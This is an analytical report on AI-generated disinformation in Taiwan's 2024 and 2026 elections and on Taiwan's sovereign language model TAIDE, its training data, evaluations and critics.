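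Doublethink Lab tested the argument with a representative survey that asked voters whether they believed stories the lab had seen the CCP promote. Niven thinks the CCP has completely failed to make Chinese rule appealing, and notes that fewer than 10% of Taiwanese consider China trustworthy. But a clear majority of KMT voters and a smaller majority of TPP voters believed a set of claims about the United States, such as that it uses Taiwan to provoke China. Around the time of the election, 57% of KMT voters distrusted the electoral system, while 66% of TPP voters trusted it. Niven thinks a campaign alleging electoral fraud has since reduced trust among TPP voters.

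The survey also contains the closest thing to evidence of changed votes. The lab asked people who had switched parties which issue had changed their minds. Among those who left the DPP for the KMT or TPP, the top answer was a conspiracy theory that the public got dangerous Taiwanese-made vaccines because of DPP corruption. People who believed this theory also tended to be less satisfied with democracy (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

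This strong correlation doesn't establish which came first. People who were already fed up with the government would be more likely to believe that it had sold them bad vaccines. Niven also gives no figure for how many people switched. Taiwanese politicians spread vaccine allegations too, including KMT legislators at their Medigen press conference, and a voter who heard the story from them would give the same answer as one who heard it from a Chinese troll account. Niven accepts that the CCP often amplifies stories that local people start, but infers from the scale of its campaigns that it probably bears significant responsibility. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, and it didn't separate AI-made material from other material.

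Jao raises another possible harm, the "liar's dividend". Once people know that fakes are easy to make, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. AI propaganda could contribute to this even if nobody believed the videos, and the harm would not show up in view counts or election results.

### Did the fakes polarise voters?

Austin Wang looked for changes in opinion after one fake video, which he describes in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025). On 9 January 2024, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok released an altered version of Lai's campaign video *On the Road*. Synthetic speech and lip movements made him appear to admit to having an illegitimate child. Hundreds of personal accounts and groups on Facebook shared it. This is hard to reconcile with Wendiggensen's finding of no engagement, although some of the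 accounts were fakes with AI-generated profile pictures.

Wang found that public interest in the rumour rose sharply after the video's release. The video had no significant effect on public opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated him lower than before. The foundation concludes that the disinformation did not change the election result but contributed to polarisation.

The evidence for polarisation is thin. It comes from comparing opinions before and after 9 January, and the video wasn't the only thing that changed. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, by Hung, Fu and colleagues, traces the same rumour to posts on X and a hacker forum, with a supposed DNA report. The mainstream media reported it on 9 and 10 January, and a KMT legislative candidate referred to it in public. Voters could have turned against Lai because of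 the news coverage without seeing the altered video. Partisans also tend to harden their views in the last days of a campaign, even without deepfakes.

The effect was also probably small. Lai's opponents won about 60% of the vote between them, so if their supporters had turned sharply against him, the overall average should have fallen too, unless his own supporters had warmed to him at the same time. The video may have made some of his opponents' supporters dislike him more, but the evidence does not show that AI polarised Taiwan.

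Hung and colleagues claim more broadly that false information does not influence political decisions in the short term but does influence debate about national identity and relations with China in the long term. They worked from news reports, government documents and civic groups' publications, which are useful for tracing a rumour but can't show whether it affected voters in the short or long term.

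### Which stories spread

*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* (Chang, Wang and Fang, 2024) is the most detailed academic study of what circulated before the election. Its data run from 12 January to 10 November 2023, before most of the AI fakes appeared.

The researchers began with about 41,000 messages from the chat app LINE that users had forwarded to the fact-checking group Cofacts, whose volunteers had judged them to be misinformation. They used software to sort the messages into 34 topics, then searched public Facebook groups for the headlines and links in one large topic, relations between Taiwan, the United States and China. They also collected about two million posts and comments from PTT and looked for users who repeatedly commented on the same posts.

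The US–China topic contained 10,826 messages, compared with 2,371 in a topic of attacks on the DPP. One message claimed that the United States saw Taiwan, like Ukraine, as an "investment" in a cheap war. Others said that American money-printing had lowered Taiwanese wages. About 52% of the narratives about the United States portrayed it as weak or in decline, while only about 28% mentioned a Taiwanese political party. Such propaganda could help a party that favours closer ties with Beijing without naming it.

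On Facebook, the researchers found 4,632 posts, mostly in groups that supported the KMT or identified with the Republic of China, Taiwan's formal name. The posts drew 227,125 engagements, or about 49 each. On PTT, the researchers found a cluster of accounts whose activity jumped at exactly 10 a.m. They suspected coordination but did not prove who was behind it.

This study counted items and measured engagement. It also shows which messages LINE users found suspicious enough to forward, but these may not be the ones they found convincing. The results fit Doublethink Lab's survey, since claims that circulated in KMT-leaning groups were also popular with KMT voters. But many Taiwanese have distrusted the United States since it switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979, so these posts may have reached people who already agreed with them without changing anyone's mind.

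### Explanations for Taiwan's resilience

ASPI's analysts attribute the minimal impact to the resilience of Taiwan's civil society, and give the government partial credit for warning the public and cracking down on fake polls. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, also credits regulation, efforts to build trust in the media, and "prebunking", or warning people about a false story or technique before they encounter it.

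The videos' poor quality is probably a better explanation for the low engagement than fact-checking. Early exposure is the most plausible of the other explanations for the "Secret History" videos, because most of the YouTube accounts were only one to four days old when Wang exposed them. But Dragonbridge's videos also got little engagement in 2023, across many subjects and countries, even though Taiwanese fact-checkers weren't involved. Butler describes robotic voices and awkward phrases that sounded machine-translated.

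The rumour about Lai's supposed child was a harder test, and Taiwan did less well on it. Hung and colleagues write that mainstream outlets lack adequate verification and sometimes help spread disinformation. Public broadcasters may be more careful, but researchers can't credit them with protecting voters without showing that the broadcasters' audiences believed fewer false stories than other people did.

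The 2023 deepfake law is the weakest explanation, because nobody appears to have used its removal procedure. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, explains how it operates:

1. A candidate who appears in a suspected deepfake asks the police for a forensic examination.
2. If the police confirm that it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it.
3. The platforms have two days to comply, or the Central Election Commission can fine them.

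The commission must receive a copy of every removal request, so its count should be complete. It had received none by May 2026. Lin reports that press coverage in late September confirmed the law's record.

Lin blames the law's narrow scope and vague definitions, among other problems. Only candidates, prospective candidates and people on either side of a recall vote can use it. They must wait for the official election notice, which usually comes 40 to 120 days before a vote, so the law didn't cover the fake Ko Wen-je audio of August 2023. The police must also decide whether a clip "convincingly" imitates someone, which can mean judging satire, and forensic tests may be inconclusive. The procedure is also slow. The altered Lai video spread on 9 January, four days before the vote, and the platforms' two-day deadline would have started only after the police had finished their work.

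The same reforms introduced prison sentences of up to seven years for election deepfakes, according to Hung and colleagues. The penalty might deter someone in Taipei, but probably not an operator in China.

### What the 2026 elections add

The figures for reach in 2026 are much larger than anything Google reported for the "Secret History" videos.

| Source of the figure | Material counted | Result |
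|---|---|---|
| Doublethink Lab | Posts by 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts | 25.2 million views |
| FactLink, a digital literacy group | All videos from 158 Facebook accounts that made or shared AI political videos | 675 million views |
| BBC Verify and The Reporter | More than 500 fake videos since May 2025 | Tens of millions of views |
| Taiwanese government | More than 2,150 AI videos from about 260 accounts | 2.35 million interactions |

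Radio Free Asia reports that Doublethink Lab identified 243 Threads accounts that posed as Taiwanese, but could get view data for only 100 of them. Those 100 accounts drew 25.2 million views, slightly more than one for every person in Taiwan, but a smaller group of heavy users could have produced most of the views, and some viewers may live elsewhere. The figure is good evidence that the posts reached real users' feeds, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

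FactLink's figure of 675 million covers every video the 158 accounts published, not just the AI-made political ones. Only 28 of the accounts are known to have ever had a manager outside Taiwan.

The figures from the BBC and the government are more specific to AI. 洪 reports that more than half of the views in the BBC's set came in the four months before the vote. The government's figure, which 曾 reports, works out at almost 1,100 interactions per video. The 260 accounts are unlikely to have produced all of these, since each would have had to interact about 9,000 times. Other fake accounts could have helped, as they did for Dragonbridge. Still, the fact that AI videos got almost no engagement in 2024 doesn't mean they get none in 2026.

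The election results don't settle whether the material persuaded people. Ronkin (2026) reports in *What to Know About Taiwan's 2026 Local Election Outcomes* that the DPP won ten of the top city and county posts, while the KMT, which had won 14 in 2022, lost three. So the DPP, the target of most of the fakes, did fairly well. Asked about this at a press conference on 4 December, Doublethink Lab's chairperson replied that votes have more than one cause and that China puts different resources into different places. Other experts told Radio Free Asia that the campaign had deepened polarisation, but offered no measurement of it.

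Puma Shen lost in Taipei after an anonymous account called "Blue Sky 1010" spread insinuations about his private life in the last days of the campaign, but nobody has measured how many votes he lost because of them. SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026) describes a Taiwan AI Labs report that identified 641 coordinated accounts and found that about 90% of the revelations came in the final 72 hours. An attack that late leaves little time to survey voters before and after it. Shen believes that people who don't usually follow politics are easily taken in by such smears.

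It may not have been Chinese or made with AI, either. Taiwan AI Labs called the operation highly localised. Police traced connections to South Korea, India and Singapore, but have not named an operator or confirmed whether the images that circulated were real. Domestic disinformation was common in this election. Chew reports that 145 of the 251 election disinformation cases police had handled by 16 November involved Taiwanese suspects and had gone to the judicial authorities.

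Researchers also know most about the platforms that are easiest to study. The chief operating officer of Watchout, a Taiwanese civic group that investigated Facebook pages, said it and the other groups had focused on Facebook and Threads because they provide more public data, not because they were necessarily the most affected. About 83% of Taiwanese use LINE, according to Chang, Wang and Fang, but outsiders can't see how many people receive a video in its private groups.

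## Why did Taiwan build its own language model, and can it counter Chinese influence?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yuh-Jye Lee, the researcher who started TAIDE, noticed that the chatbot gave very "Chinese" answers to questions in Mandarin, according to the online magazine Domino Theory. He wanted a Taiwanese model to prevent an "invasion" of Chinese or Chinese-trained AI. The National Science and Technology Council launched the project in April 2023, a month after the Chinese company Baidu released its chatbot, ERNIE Bot.

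Lee didn't expect to beat the large AI companies. Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and journalists, reports that he thought Taiwan was too democratic to ban ERNIE Bot or TikTok. He feared that young people would take to ERNIE Bot as they had to TikTok. With a Taiwanese model, he said, "at least people have a choice".

### Three different problems

Western models pick up mainland Chinese habits from their training text. Chang Chau-lyan, who heads Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), says in Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026) that 90% of the Chinese-language text in the leading international models comes from China. Liao Ming-hui, a researcher at a Taiwanese economics institute, gave examples in the Taipei Times. For "digital transformation", ChatGPT used China's term, *shuzi zhuanxing*, instead of Taiwan's, *shuwei zhuanxing*.

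A model trained on mainland text can also pick up mainland facts and opinions without its developers intending it. The blogger iamhlb (2026), in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, reports that Taiwan's AI evaluation centre found some American models giving the Chinese answer to questions on which Taiwan and the PRC differ. The digital minister's examples included which mountain is the highest, Yushan in Taiwan or Everest in the PRC, and whether the media's job is to watch the government or to speak for it.

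The slant in Chinese models is deliberate. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites secession or undermines national unity. The chatbot DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, reflects these rules. *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry*, an article from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, reports that it evaded questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests as "beyond my scope" and kept close to the CCP's positions on Taiwan. The article also cites research that more than 85% of DeepSeek's outputs are censored, a figure that can only refer to answers to politically sensitive questions.

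The Taiwanese government barred its agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025, citing information security. Private citizens can still use it, so Lee's argument about choice applies to most of the population.

TAIDE does nothing to stop AI-generated propaganda, such as the fake videos of Puma Shen, because propagandists choose their own software and voters who use TAIDE will still see the videos on Facebook. TAIDE could even help a propagandist. Anyone can download it, and it writes articles in Taiwanese Mandarin, so an operator in China could use it to avoid the mainland wording that investigators look for. Nobody has reported a case of this, and other models can probably do the same.

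TAIDE can therefore help people avoid mainland wording and slanted answers, but only if they use it or a product built on it.

### How the team makes TAIDE

Language models process text as tokens, which are characters, words or pieces of words. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and software adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more likely. Training a model from scratch takes trillions of tokens and enormous computing power, so TAIDE's developers start with a model that someone else has trained.

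1. They take an open base model, which its maker has published for others to adapt. They used Meta's Llama 2, then Llama 3 and 3.1, and since August 2025 they have used Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.
2. For the 2024 versions, they added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to the vocabulary. A vocabulary designed mainly for English breaks many Chinese characters into several tokens, which makes a model slower and uses up the space it has for a text.
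3. They give the model further training. It goes on predicting the next token, but now in Taiwanese text, so its existing parameters shift towards Taiwanese usage.
4. They tune it with examples of the work it should do: summaries, letters, articles and translation between Chinese and English in both directions.

Training TAIDE took little computing power by the industry's standards. *TAIDE*, a short project page by Oscar Li, lists 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and 2,336 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for the Llama 3 version. According to the project's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, the team finished training and basic tests within four days of Llama 3's release, which works out at about 24 chips running day and night.

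The team uses only text it has a legal right to use. Its licensed sources include the Central News Agency, the Public Television Service, government agencies, online dictionaries and Taiwan Panorama. The magazine therefore supplies text to TAIDE, which it says suits Taiwanese culture far better than any foreign model does.

TAIDE's first public model, with 7 billion parameters, came out on 15 April 2024 and was free for commercial use. A 13-billion-parameter version was for research only. The science council said both performed comparably to ChatGPT 3.5 on tasks such as translation, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system to expand applications* (2024). OpenAI had released a much better model, GPT-4, about a year earlier.

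The newest model on the timeline is Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602, released on 13 February 2026. The developers added a round of training on high-quality Taiwanese data, and say the model now has a better grasp of Taiwan's culture, geography and history and sounds less like a translation. They announced it without test scores, so it is hard to tell how much it improved.

### The model that named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader

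Another Taiwanese model shows how much the choice of training text matters. In October 2023 researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of CKIP-Llama-2-7b, a chatbot that writes Traditional Chinese. Asked who "our country's leader" was, it named Xi Jinping. It gave the national day as 1 October, the PRC's national day, instead of 10 October, Taiwan's.

The academy quickly withdrew the model and explained that a small team had made it on a limited budget. Global Voices reports that the team had taken open-source training data in Simplified Chinese and converted it into Traditional characters. Conversion doesn't change a text's point of view, so "our country" in a text from Beijing still means the PRC.

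Politicians treated the affair as a national security issue. Even Sean Liao of the KMT said smuggled-in data posed a greater risk than TikTok. But there is no evidence that anyone smuggled in data, and the academy's explanation that an underfunded team took a shortcut is enough to account for the answers.

The failure is also fairly good evidence that TAIDE's method can work. The base model was Llama 2, the American model that TAIDE's team also used at the time, and adding a modest amount of text was apparently enough to make its answers reflect a PRC citizen's view of the world. Adding Taiwanese text should likewise be able to shift a model's answers toward a Taiwanese view.

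### How far can a small corpus go?

Finding enough Traditional Chinese text is difficult. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, opened an inquiry after the Academia Sinica affair. Its report criticises officials for leaving TAIDE's team to gather this text on its own. The team had obtained only 58 datasets from the public sector, and only two of those were available in full on the government's open data site.

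The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) responded to the shortage by putting a public collection of training text, the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, online in December 2025. More than 200 government agencies have taken part. The corpus grew from 0.6 billion to 6.5 billion tokens in its first year, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). About 3.5 billion of those tokens came from the environment ministry and deal with subjects such as water quality and climate. A set of Hakka-language resources, publications and historical material added only about 20 million, CNA reported in July.

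NVIDIA's description of Gemma 3 gives 12 trillion tokens for the version that TAIDE now uses.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Hakka material in the government corpus | 20 million |
| Environment ministry's documents | 3.5 billion |
| Whole government corpus, December 2026 | 6.5 billion |
| Traditional Chinese text used for TAIDE's Llama 3 version | 43 billion |
| Google's training text for Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion |

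The base model was thus trained on about 1,850 times as many tokens as the corpus contains. Even TAIDE's own training in 2024 used more than six times as much text as the corpus now holds.

A small corpus can still make a difference because further training doesn't have to teach the model Chinese from scratch. The base model's training data already included both *shuzi* and *shuwei*, so the added text only has to make *shuwei*, the Taiwanese word, more likely. The same is true of an answer that appears constantly in Taiwanese text, such as the president's name.

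The developers of *SARC-Taigi-LLM-27b*, a model for Taiwanese Hokkien, measured an effect of this kind. They trained Gemma 3 12B further on Hokkien text, then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about short passages. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. The test measured comprehension rather than political answers, but the base model is the same one TAIDE uses.

Further training works less well for subjects that the new text hardly mentions, because the model still relies on what it learned from the original trillions of tokens, including the mainland material. Three and a half billion tokens of environmental reports should help a model write about river pollution in Taiwanese terms, but they will do little to change its answers about the island's legal status. The corpus can therefore contribute less against Chinese influence than its tenfold growth suggests.

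### How well do the models answer?

The government's AI Product and System Evaluation Center has published monthly tests of language models since October 2025. The tests use Chinese and social studies questions from the past five years of Taiwan's university entrance exam, plus a set of questions on "Taiwan values". The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said the values questions cover only points on which Taiwan's government and opposition agree with each other but not with China. *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (吳, 2026) gives the results announced on 2 September for 188 models from the United States, Europe, China and Taiwan.

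OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. A model from the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth. The minister said that it has 30 billion parameters and that each of the top three has more than a trillion. Two other Taiwanese developers, APMIC and Foxconn's research institute, had models in the top 20.

These results weaken the case for a national model. If the best three models for Taiwanese language, society and values are all American, a Taiwanese user doesn't need a local one to get an answer that fits Taiwan. However, Max Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that ACE-1 came first on the values questions in the results published in May. A model that recognises the Taiwanese answer in an exam may also still use mainland wording when asked to write an essay.

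TAIDE is not among the models that 吳 names. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, said that the evaluation centre had begun testing it as a pilot, but there seems to be no published comparison of how TAIDE, ChatGPT and DeepSeek answer the same politically sensitive questions, even though the project began with a complaint about ChatGPT's answers. The claim that TAIDE gives less "Chinese" answers rests on its training data and its developers' statements.

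### Objections to the project

TAIDE depends on American companies. Chang lists three elements of sovereign AI: data, computing power and models. Taiwan controls the text it adds and the supercomputers it trains on, but the supercomputers use Nvidia's designs, and Google did most of the model's training. *從國際 AI 發展趨勢探析我國主權 AI 推展策略* (林, 2025), a Taiwanese official's personal study, names dependence on others for computing power as a weakness, along with scarce data and the loss of skilled people abroad.

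Tai Hao-chun of Shih Hsin University argues in Newtalk's *AI 主權非「全都自己來」* (2026) that AI sovereignty need not mean building everything from chips to models at home, because no country does that alone. The argument is reasonable as far as supply goes. Once the team has downloaded an open model, it can run it on servers in Taiwan indefinitely, and companies can use TAIDE without sending their data abroad. But to keep up, the team needs others to keep publishing good base models, and its own model inherits whatever the base model learned from mainland material.

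Another objection is that TAIDE is too weak to attract the people it should protect. Lee told Domino Theory that the first versions were small because the team lacked enough legally usable text for anything larger. Chang replies that TAIDE was meant only for a few office tasks, such as drafting emails, and not as a Taiwanese ChatGPT. This is fair to the engineers but hard to reconcile with Lee's hope of giving young people an alternative to ERNIE Bot, since they are unlikely to choose a chatbot for those tasks.

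More than 6,000 people downloaded the first model in under two weeks, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). In June 2026, TAIDE's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, showed about 1,000 downloads over roughly the previous 30 days for the newest version and 1,300 for the one based on Llama 3.1. These are small numbers for a country of 23 million, though a single downloaded copy could serve all of a bank's customers or never be used.

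Wesley Kuo, who runs the Taiwanese AI company Ubitus, told AmCham Taiwan that work on TAIDE seemed to have stalled in 2025, and the developers didn't answer the magazine's questions. TAIDE has had two releases since then, and CNA reported that in June 2026 NCHC began offering computing power and workshops to companies that build on it.

The corpus may eventually matter more than the model. MODA says that both foreign and Taiwanese developers, including TAIDE's, have applied to use it. If OpenAI or Google trained on it, Taiwanese wording could reach people who have never heard of TAIDE. Demand has been modest so far. SETN reported 59 applicants when the corpus held about 2 billion tokens.

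Some critics worry more about the Taiwanese government's views shaping the model than about Beijing's. Alice Yang of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese think tank, told Domino Theory that she distrusts government-funded AI because governments care more about control than about free thought. The corpus gives her concern some support. When it held 1.46 billion tokens, Lin Yi-jing said that most of the material was government regulations, research reports and publicity. A model trained on such text might well present official policy more favorably than a newspaper would, even if no official asked for that.

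Yang's colleague Tu Chen-yi wants developers to disclose their training data and warn users about biases. Ju-Chun Ko, a KMT legislator who supports sovereign AI, wants civic groups to audit the government's model. Outsiders can already download TAIDE and check its answers themselves. Limiting the values test to points the parties agree on is also a sensible precaution, though a ministry still decides which points those are.

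Taiwan also has models that the state doesn't run, such as TAME, which a National Taiwan University laboratory trained on 500 billion tokens with money from several Taiwanese companies. AmCham Taiwan reports that in 2024 TAME beat GPT-4o and Claude across 39 evaluations with 3,000 questions. Lin Yen-ting, one of its developers, said that open models learn from "a snapshot of the internet" in which China dominates the Chinese-language part. He said his team wanted to pick out the Taiwanese material and train the model on it again.

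TAIONE, a private foundation, opened on 30 July 2026. It plans to spend NT$300 million (about US$10 million) over three years on open-source AI, sovereign AI, training engineers and helping companies adopt AI, according to *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million* (Chong Jing, 2026). At the price of US$30,000 per chip that Domino Theory gave in 2024, the whole budget would buy only about 330 chips, so TAIONE's engineers, like TAIDE's, will probably have to start from a model that a foreign company has trained.
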